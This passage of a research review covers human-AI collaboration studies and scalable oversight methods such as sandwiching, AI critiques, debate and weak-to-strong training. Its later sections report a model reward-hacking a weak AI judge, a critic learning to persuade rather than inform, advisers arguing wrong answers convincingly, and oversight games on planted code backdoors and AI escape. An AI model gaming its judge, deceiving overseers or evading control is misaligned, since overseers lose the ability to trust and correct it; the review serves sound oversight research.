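None of the 74 studies tested feedback by giving it to some participants and not others, so feedback may not be the cause of the better results. The direction of the results stayed the same when the reanalysis checked 12 other features of the studies one at a time. But the most encouraging figure, 0.30, comes from only 24 comparisons, and the true value could be zero or slightly negative.

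In the three studies with published data on individual cases, people learned to follow a better AI more closely when they had useful information about its reliability. Following it more closely brings the pair's score nearer to the AI's but cannot raise it above the AI's. To do better than the AI, people have to learn when it is wrong, and they get few chances to learn this when the AI is very good. An AI that is 95% accurate makes only one or two mistakes in 30 cases.

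### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers from the AI, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. The same person can do both, as the auditor in the invoice example did when she overruled six correct verdicts and accepted eight wrong ones. If she trusted the AI more, she would overrule fewer correct verdicts but might also accept the two wrong ones she had corrected.

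*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists that looked for the source of such mistakes. The radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, but they did better when they had information about the case that the AI did not have.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the missing benefit to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they already knew. If a faint shadow on an image misleads both a radiologist and the AI, their agreement makes her more confident in the same mistake. She can therefore be too dismissive when the AI disagrees with her and too confident when it agrees.

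Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports that people gave AI advice too little weight, both in its own experiment and in the radiologists' data. The radiologists who looked for folded bowels in small children caught far fewer of the sick children than the AI did, so they must also have rejected many correct warnings.

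People can become less reluctant to accept an AI's answers as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The data covered more than 100,000 scans. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's warnings, while others accepted almost all of them.

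Agreement figures do not show whether the radiologists or the AI were right. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was reliable or begun checking it less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in patients' mortality, even though the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. This is reassuring, but mortality is an imprecise measure of diagnostic accuracy, since a missed clot does not always kill and patients die of many other causes.

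Accepting a wrong answer from the AI is not always poor judgment. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman, Kale and Hartline that many experiments give participants too little information to work out the correct answer. In those experiments, even a perfect reasoner would accept some of the AI's mistakes.

### Physicians with GPT-4

A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave doctors a more open-ended task. Fifty physicians, 26 fully qualified and 24 still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could use only conventional resources, and the other could also use GPT-4. The experts who scored the answers did not know which group each physician was in.

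Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the adjusted difference between physicians with and without GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. That interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Physicians with GPT-4 took slightly less time per case, 519 seconds compared with 565, but *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

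The scoring may have favoured GPT-4. Physicians earned points for the right diagnosis, for listing evidence for and against each possibility, and for proposing next steps. A doctor who recognises a disease quickly may write down less of this than a language model. The score therefore measures both how well someone sets out their reasoning and whether they would treat the patient correctly.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

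*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, tested two ways of working with a version of GPT-4 customised with instructions for collaborating on a diagnosis. Clinicians scored 85% with one approach and 82% with the other, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
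| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |

In the first trial, doctors with GPT-4 closed 2 points of the 18-point gap between unaided doctors and the AI. In the second, they closed 7 or 10 points of a 15-point gap. The comparison suggests but does not establish that much of the lost benefit came from how the doctors and the AI worked together, because the trials used different participants and scoring. Neither arrangement did better than the AI alone.

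Other trials have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients in five cases, which often had no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in 2026, tested different ways of presenting a language model's advice on radiology cases. Physicians who saw the model's standard output were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Both differences could be due to chance, but the paper found that the format of the advice had a large effect overall.

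### Forecasting which ventures will raise money

In business forecasting, neither the person nor the AI can know the answer in advance, whereas in medicine experts can usually agree on a right answer to score against. In *AI-augmented predictions*, 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a language model as they worked. Those with a frontier model were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions. This gain is a form of augmentation, but the comparison doesn't show whether people improved on the model's own forecasts.

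*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared people and AI directly. It used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, all launched after the AI models' training data ended. GPT-5 wrote an anonymous summary of about 500 words for each project. The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, read the summaries in pairs and predicted which project would raise more. Each model judged all 435 pairs twice, once in each order.

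A group of 346 managers did the same task, each judging only three pairs. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without technology. Csaszar and colleagues registered the predictions before the fundraising ended. After it ended, they measured how closely each ranking matched the real one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

| Forecaster | Match with the real ranking | Pairs in the right order |
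|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers as a group | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

A model picked as the best of many after the results are in will look better than it is. But the 19 models that Csaszar and colleagues compared on other tests averaged 0.51, still above the best investor. The top models also tended to do well on a second set of 26 projects, which had no human judges. The gap between Gemini and the best investor narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.063), while the gap between Gemini and the managers was clear.

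The comparison favored the models. Each manager contributed three judgments to a combined ranking, so differences between managers added noise that a single model judging every pair would avoid. Both the managers and the models also had to rely on GPT-5's summaries, whereas in practice investors can meet the founders or try the product.

The managers did much better at finding the projects that raised the most. Their top five raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, compared with about 50% for the best investor's choices. This measure depends heavily on one project, which raised $481,926, about 41% of the top five's total, so no one could have reached 85% without choosing it.

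Csaszar and colleagues then combined the rankings statistically. Adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's lowered the match from 0.74 to 0.67. Combining Gemini's ranking with GPT-5 Mini's raised it to 0.77, but that gain could be due to chance. The researchers warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person who reviews a much better forecaster's work makes that work worse.

The experiment did not test such a review. Combining two rankings lets the weaker forecaster influence every project's rank, whereas a reviewer could change the ranks of only those projects she had a particular reason to doubt. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial had that freedom with GPT-4, and their scores stayed close to those of physicians without GPT-4.

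## When a weaker partner still adds something

A person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its answer if the two make different mistakes. Suppose an AI and a surveyor each estimate the value of a house. Neither estimate tends to be too high or too low. The AI's errors have a variance (average squared size) of 1 and the surveyor's have a variance of 4, so her errors are typically twice as large. The correlation between their errors is 0.2, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together.

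If the final estimate gives the surveyor a weight of *w* and the AI a weight of 1 − *w*, its error variance is (1 − *w*)² × 1 + *w*² × 4 + 2*w*(1 − *w*) × 0.4. The 0.4 is the correlation times the two typical errors, 0.2 × 1 × 2. This simplifies to 1 − 1.2*w* + 4.2*w*², which is lowest when *w* is 0.6/4.2, or about 14%.

| Weight on the surveyor | Error variance |
|---|---|
| 0% (AI alone) | 1.00 |
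| 14% | 0.91 |
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.45 |
| 100% (surveyor alone) | 4.00 |

The weaker forecaster improves the combined forecast if her weight is below about 29% and makes it worse above that. Giving the weaker forecaster too much weight is one possible reason that adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's made the result worse.

The surveyor's estimate should get a positive weight only if the correlation between her errors and the AI's is below the ratio of the AI's typical error to hers, here 1/2. Above that, her weight is negative. With a correlation of 0.8, it is −33%, because her error is then mostly a larger version of the AI's. If her estimate is far above the AI's, both are probably too high, so the best combined estimate is below the AI's, though few people would use a second opinion that way.

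Bates and Granger proposed this method of weighting forecasts in 1969. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), the best-weighted combination never has a larger error variance than the better forecast. But this guarantee requires the true variances and correlation, which forecasters have to estimate from past cases. *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data* (2020) describes a "forecast combination puzzle", the common finding that a simple average beats carefully estimated weights. A simple average is reasonable for two forecasters of similar ability, but it would hurt accuracy here.

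### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* illustrates how much a second opinion can add. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83%. But if they always flag the same people, the second flag leaves the chance at 6.5%. A doctor who assumes independence in that case is making an error called correlation neglect, one of the two that Agarwal and colleagues found in radiologists.

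The paper models how correlation neglect affects a partnership. In the model, the person and the AI each have some of many small, equally valuable clues, and each averages their own clues to form an estimate. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. Precision is 1 divided by the error variance, so it rises with the number of clues.

Suppose the person has 100 clues, with a combined precision of 1, and what everyone knows beforehand also has a precision of 1. The AI has 150 clues, 75 of which she has too, so the overlap is 0.5. The model gives these expected losses, where lower is better:

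| Who decides | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.400 |
| Person with the AI's answer, ignoring the overlap | 0.408 |
| Person with the AI's answer, allowing for the overlap | 0.385 |
| Either one with all 175 clues | 0.364 |

The person has 25 clues that the AI lacks, enough to improve on its answer. She loses that benefit by counting the 75 shared clues twice. The last row shows that the two would do better still if they exchanged evidence instead of only conclusions.

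The model has two thresholds for the AI's precision. Above the augmentation threshold, a person who ignores the overlap does better with the AI than without it. Above the automation threshold, the AI alone does better than the person using it. The pair is better than both only between the two. With the person's precision still at 1, the thresholds are:

| Overlap | AI starts to help at | AI alone becomes better at |
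|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | any precision | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | any precision | 1.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Combining the two answers helps over a narrower range of AI strength when the person's and the AI's information overlaps more. A weak AI that mostly repeats what the person knows adds little new information to make up for the double counting, so it has to be stronger before it helps. The person also has less new information to add to a strong AI's answer, so double counting cancels her contribution at a lower level of AI strength. At an overlap of 0.75, the range disappears, and beyond that the more precise of the two should decide alone.

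The model's formulas allow an exception to the paper's conclusion that the AI alone will eventually do better if AI keeps improving and people keep making this mistake. Suppose the AI can never obtain more than 200 clues, including 50 of the person's 100. As it improves, it gains shared and new clues in about the same proportion, so the overlap stays near 0.25. Even with all 200 clues, its precision is only 2, below the threshold of 2.56. The person with the AI still does better than the AI alone, with a loss of 0.313 compared with 0.333, because the AI cannot obtain the person's other 50 clues.

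### Sending each case to one party

A different approach lets only one party decide each case. In learning to defer, developers train a system to predict whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right about a case, and the system sends the case to that party. One of the experiments described earlier divided images between an AI and people this way.

In the invoice example, the AI got 90 of 100 invoices right and the auditor got 80. Suppose 10 of the invoices are handwritten, and the AI gets five of those right and the auditor gets nine. Of the other 90, the AI gets 85 right and the auditor gets 71. If the auditor takes the handwritten invoices and the AI takes the rest, they get 9 + 85 = 94 right. The auditor doesn't review the AI's answers, so she can't overrule correct ones.

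To train such a system, developers need past cases for which they know the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. These records go out of date when the AI or the person changes. If the next version of the AI reads handwriting as well as the auditor does, the system should stop sending her those invoices.

### Why stated confidence is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no simpler rule based on how confident both parties are, such as averaging their answers or following the more confident one, is safe, even if both are perfectly calibrated. When a calibrated party gives many patients an 80% chance of being ill, 80% of them are ill.

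The following example uses the same construction as the proof. A doctor and an AI each give a probability that a patient is ill. In each row, the doctor gives the first probability for half the patients and the AI gives it for the other half.

| One party's probability | The other's | Patients | Actually ill | Verdict from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 4 | 0 | Ill |
| 80% | 100% | 16 | 16 | Ill |
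| 33% | 100% | 2 | 2 | Ill |

Both parties are calibrated. Each gives 10 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and eight of them are. Each gives three patients a 33% chance, and one of them is ill. Each party alone makes three mistakes if it calls a patient ill whenever its probability is above 50%. Averaging their probabilities leads to four mistakes, and so does following whichever party is more confident about each patient.

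Peng and colleagues showed that examples like this exist for almost every rule. A rule that never does worse than the *less* accurate party must always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions scored by the number of correct answers. It applies to rules that use only the stated probabilities, involve no randomness, and have to work for every possible pattern of errors.

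That last condition is hard to meet, so the theorem doesn't mean averaging usually fails. It also doesn't apply to estimates scored by squared error, for which a simple average is never worse than the less accurate party. In the house example, equal weights gave a variance of 1.45, worse than the AI's 1 but much better than the surveyor's 4.

Calibrated confidence shows how often each party is right, but not how often it is right when the other disagrees. Someone who had seen enough past cases like those in the table would know that 80% from one party and 33% from the other means the patient is healthy, and would get all 22 right. Learning to defer uses records of such cases, so the theorem does not apply to it. The same is true of the method in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which estimates the correlation between human and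 machine judgments from data.

The exception for certainty suggests that a person who is the weaker partner could let the AI decide and overrule it only when she is sure. For example, if an AI diagnoses appendicitis, a nurse who knows that the patient's appendix has been removed can safely reject the diagnosis. But people who feel certain are sometimes wrong, unlike the certain party in the theorem.

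### Do current models make different mistakes?

A person using a new AI model often has no such records. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when she can still be sure of improving her own forecasts. If she knows only that the AI's predictions have some minimum relationship to the truth, a cautious formula guarantees an improvement as long as her errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. A positive correlation between their errors reduces the guaranteed gain and, if high enough, eliminates it.

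They tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, both released in 2025, on two sets of forecasts that people had also made. One set covered future events, using questions from ForecastBench, and the other covered the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments, so neither set met the condition for a guaranteed gain.

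Byun and Wilder then tried prompts meant to make the models think differently from people. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned the correlation negative. A prompt for contrarian reasoning changed it to −0.338 on the survey experiments, where the AI was the weaker forecaster. The prompt raised the mean squared error of the AI's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but adding them to the recalibrated human forecasts reduced the human error by about 6%, compared with 3% for the ordinary prompt.

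The ForecastBench result is harder to trust. The mean squared error was 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the AI, but answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Whatever made both look so much worse than that could also have inflated the correlation between their errors.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines how people used AI advice in seven clinical studies. Clinicians answered, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The paper proves the earlier point for people who never reject an answer they share with the AI: they can beat a more accurate AI only if they overrule it rightly more often than wrongly. The last two columns count the right and wrong overrulings.

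| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Rightly overruled | Wrongly overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
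| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Synergy occurred only in the last three studies, where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, though only slightly more accurate on spine X-rays. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the clinicians were wrong more often than right when they overruled it.

Yet the weaker clinicians could still add something, since across those four studies their first answers were right in 52% of the readings that the AI got wrong. But when they disagreed with the AI, they could not tell whether it was wrong. The 52% figure may overstate what people could add to a real system, because all four studies used a simulated AI, whose errors may have differed more from the clinicians' than a real one's would.

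These failures seem to have come from clinicians overruling the AI too often, since they kept their own answer in 74% of disagreements across the four studies. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

### Which contributions last

A second opinion based on the same evidence becomes less valuable as AI improves. If the AI in the house example cuts its error variance from 1 to 0.25 and the correlation stays at 0.2, the best weight on the surveyor's estimate falls from 14% to 1.3%, and including it reduces the variance by only about 0.3%. At an AI variance of 0.16, the best weight is zero. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object that the usual test for synergy ignores the size of the gain and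 the effort it takes. A 0.3% gain would pass that test but probably wouldn't justify the cost of the surveyor's visit.

Private information can instead become more valuable as the AI improves. Suppose the surveyor has found damp behind a wall, which appears in no record the AI can use, and not knowing about it adds 1 to the AI's error variance. If the AI's other errors add 3, telling it about the damp removes a quarter of the total. If better training cuts those other errors to 0.25, telling it removes four-fifths. Better reasoning from the existing records won't reveal the damp, though a sensor or a better record could. The surveyor doesn't need to estimate the price herself, since she could report the damp and let the AI do it.

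A person's preferences are private in a similar way. An AI can learn to predict many of them, but if the owner decides she would rather keep a damp house than sell it cheaply, a prediction based on what she used to want is out of date.

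## 2021 to 2026: judging work one could not do

A person who can no longer improve an AI's answer may still be able to tell whether it is right. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm within a minute that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a mathematician can follow each step of a proof she would never have found, and a programmer can run tests on code she could not have written.

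This advantage depends on the work having parts that someone can check separately. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), step-by-step checking suits mathematics, where the steps have verifiable answers, but open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such answers. Software tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of an AI that writes a million lines of extremely complex code, where people could not reliably judge whether the code did what they wanted or was safe to run.

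Judging a long report or a business strategy can be as hard as producing it. A reader can check every sentence of a report against its source and still miss that it leaves out an important study, unless she already knows the field. To judge whether a strategy is the best available, a manager has to think of the alternatives, which is most of the work of devising one. People who review an AI's work also have to maintain their skill, which can fade without practice, and keep applying it when an agent asks for approval many times a day.

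Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. These methods are hard to test on work that nobody can judge, because there is no way to check whether the supervisor's assessment was correct.

### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this problem. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then grade the result. This design is known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature, and doctors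 would then check the advice.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using an answer key in place of the experts. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. The other group had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, too little time to read it. Each participant answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model and another 100 without it.

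| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Estimated expert level | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model at its best, which is synergy. They did this largely by cross-examining the model. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation in between to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the reading task, they asked for quotes they could look up in the story. They learned to trust the model's facts but to doubt its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

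Real oversight would be harder than in this study. The participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could find out which tactics worked. On the exam questions, they were as accurate alone as the model was with a simple prompt, so the model was not far beyond them. Each task also had only five participants. Bowman and colleagues left out the best one from each group for outperforming the model unaided, which removed the people the model was least likely to help.

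Using the model also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, which took them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Some accepted false claims from the model because the claims sounded plausible and they knew too little to object.

### Critiques written by AI

A second AI can look for mistakes in the first one's answer, so the judge can check specific claims instead of the whole answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts earlier findings that such critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported flaws that did not exist. Larger models' work was harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

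Elasky and colleagues tested critiques with AI judges. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with the solution and argued its case. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions that the first model defended with no critic.

The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. The gain was 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, mostly because the judge got better at rejecting wrong ones. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

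A judge could benefit from critiques even if it could rarely solve the problem itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%, yet Pro's critiques raised Flash's score as a judge by 14 points. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish that these two conditions explain the difference.

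People can also write critiques of answers they could not have produced. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people did worse on mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam than a small AI model, which got 46.1% right. When people critiqued the model's answers, they reached 53.1%, and when they critiqued AI-written critiques of those answers, they reached 56.3%. On an English test, people took 22.4 minutes to answer the questions but 15.5 minutes to critique the critiques of a larger model's answers. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from two parties working on each question, rather than from judging being easier than answering.

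A shared critique can also make judges agree for the wrong reason. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but if a critique anchors everyone who reads it, adding more judges is less of a check than it seems.

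### Debate before a less informed judge

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, assuming that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

The key experiment is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). It used questions about science-fiction stories, and each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two AI debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each debater defended a different answer for three rounds and could quote the story. Software marked the quotes that really appeared in it. In another condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

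| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 60% | 48% |
| One AI arguing for one answer | 78% | 54% |
| Two AIs debating | 88% | 76% |

Guessing would score 50%. Human judges who followed a debate did about as well as people in earlier research who had read the story and scored 89%. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference. When judges chose wrongly, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotes.

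The debaters' only advantage over the judge in this experiment was that they had read the story. Much of their value to the judge may therefore have come from finding evidence, which helps less when the judge can already see everything. Elasky and colleagues report that studies without a hidden text found smaller gains from debate, or none.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. People were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but it left people only about 8 percentage points above guessing. Consultancy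 did not help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, most others did not change significantly, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with a cheaper model therefore cannot assume that debate will help it as it helped people.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

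Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked how much a supervisor's mistakes matter if the AI already understands the task. Suppose a child sorts film reviews into positive and negative but gets the sarcastic ones wrong. An adult looking at the two piles will see what the child was trying to do and can sort the sarcastic reviews correctly. Similarly, a strong model might learn from a weak supervisor's labels what task to do, without copying the mistakes.

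To test this, they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a strong model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

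If the weak model scores 60, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 80, the student recovers (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 15/20, or 75%, of the gap. A student that only matches the weak model recovers 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling recovers 100%.

| Task | Gap typically recovered |
|---|---|
| Language tasks | About half |
| Language tasks, with extra weight on the student's own confident answers | Nearly 80% |
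| Chess puzzles | From about 0% to over 40% |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% |

The low figure in the last row matters most for AI assistants, because RLHF trains them using predictions of what people prefer. If a weak supervisor can teach a stronger model so little about those preferences, human ratings may be a poor way to train an assistant far more capable than its raters.

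Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap in ability was large, they often improved at first and then got worse as they fitted the faulty labels more closely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the method needs a good supervisor and a student that does not train too long on the supervisor's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that the student can end up worse than its supervisor when the new examples differ from those the supervisor learned from, as happened on 11 of 19 sets of distorted images.

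Burns and colleagues point out that their setup may be easier than supervising an AI that surpasses people. Their strong models had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks. Knowledge that no person has might be harder to draw out, and an AI that is very good at predicting people might copy human mistakes more easily than it would copy a small model's mistakes.

### Success as the gap widens

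In the chess puzzles, the share of the gap recovered fell from over 40% to almost nothing as the difference between the two models grew. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found a steady decline on an image-recognition benchmark. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which trained models to follow human preferences, also found larger improvements when the supervisor and the student were closer in size.

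On the language tasks, by contrast, larger students recovered more of the gap. Perhaps the strongest models already understood those tasks so well that the labels only had to identify them. A weak supervisor can therefore sometimes succeed despite a wide gap, but it is hard to predict on which tasks.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the success of oversight depends on the ability gap between an overseer and a stronger AI that is trying to win. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent, and used the results to estimate how skill in each role depended on a model's general ability. They then calculated the overseer's chance of success against an AI rated 400 Elo points higher in general ability. For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%.

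| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Random play would almost never win the other games. Success generally fell further as the gap grew, although in debate it could only drop toward 50%.

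These estimates already assume the best use of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every one has to succeed. If three steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 51%. In some games, one large step was better than several small ones. Burns and colleagues got similarly mixed results from training a series of gradually larger students. It helped with chess, helped only slightly with language tasks and did not help with predicting preferences.

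Engels and colleagues based their percentages on lines fitted to results from simplified games, so the percentages do not measure how often real oversight fails. The models were also playing roles, and the planted faults were simpler than those in real attacks. The comparison between games is more informative, because greater ability helped different sides. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained little. In the code game, greater ability helped the side planting the faults more than the side looking for them.

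### Persuaded or informed?

All the methods that rely on a judge's verdict share a weakness, because an argument can convince a judge without being right. A commenter on Cotra's post thought the most likely failure was a system "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". The experts in a sandwiching experiment would catch this, but nobody could reliably catch it in work that even the experts cannot judge.

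Khan and colleagues found direct evidence of this in consultancy. The more persuasive they made the lone adviser, the less accurate its AI judge became. They suggest that the models already defended right answers well, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of AI has the same structure, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But the experiment probably exaggerates the everyday risk, because its adviser was told to defend a wrong answer half the time and an ordinary assistant is not.

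People also have limited natural protection against false arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models argued for true or false claims in conversation. When people were unsure, true and false claims persuaded them equally well. False claims did relatively worse only when people were already confident of the truth. People gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of answers were both confident and correct. People also seldom ask an AI about things they are sure they know. True claims had a smaller advantage over false ones when the persuader was an AI rather than a human.

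Training can make the problem worse by rewarding whatever the judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. The judge's approval kept rising even as the share of correct answers began to fall. Adding a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution kept the judge reliable for much longer.

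The model's best score was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when it trained on the right answers. The critic therefore recovered 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training without it and training on the right answers, which is only about 2 percentage points. It is more important that accuracy held up as training went on, since developers without an answer key would not know when to stop. An even weaker judge was misled sooner, but letting the model reply to the critic made up for this.

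The critic also learned to persuade rather than inform. It wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to this kind of persuasion by default, and acknowledge that a short critique may leave out explanations that would have helped the judge.

The best reply to the objection is that persuasiveness can favor the truth when a debater faces an opponent. In Khan and colleagues' debates, but not in consultancy, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because greater skill helped the side with the right answer more. But the debaters had to support their claims with quotes that software could verify. Khan and colleagues concede that without those quotes, a debater could invent a version of the story that made its answer correct.

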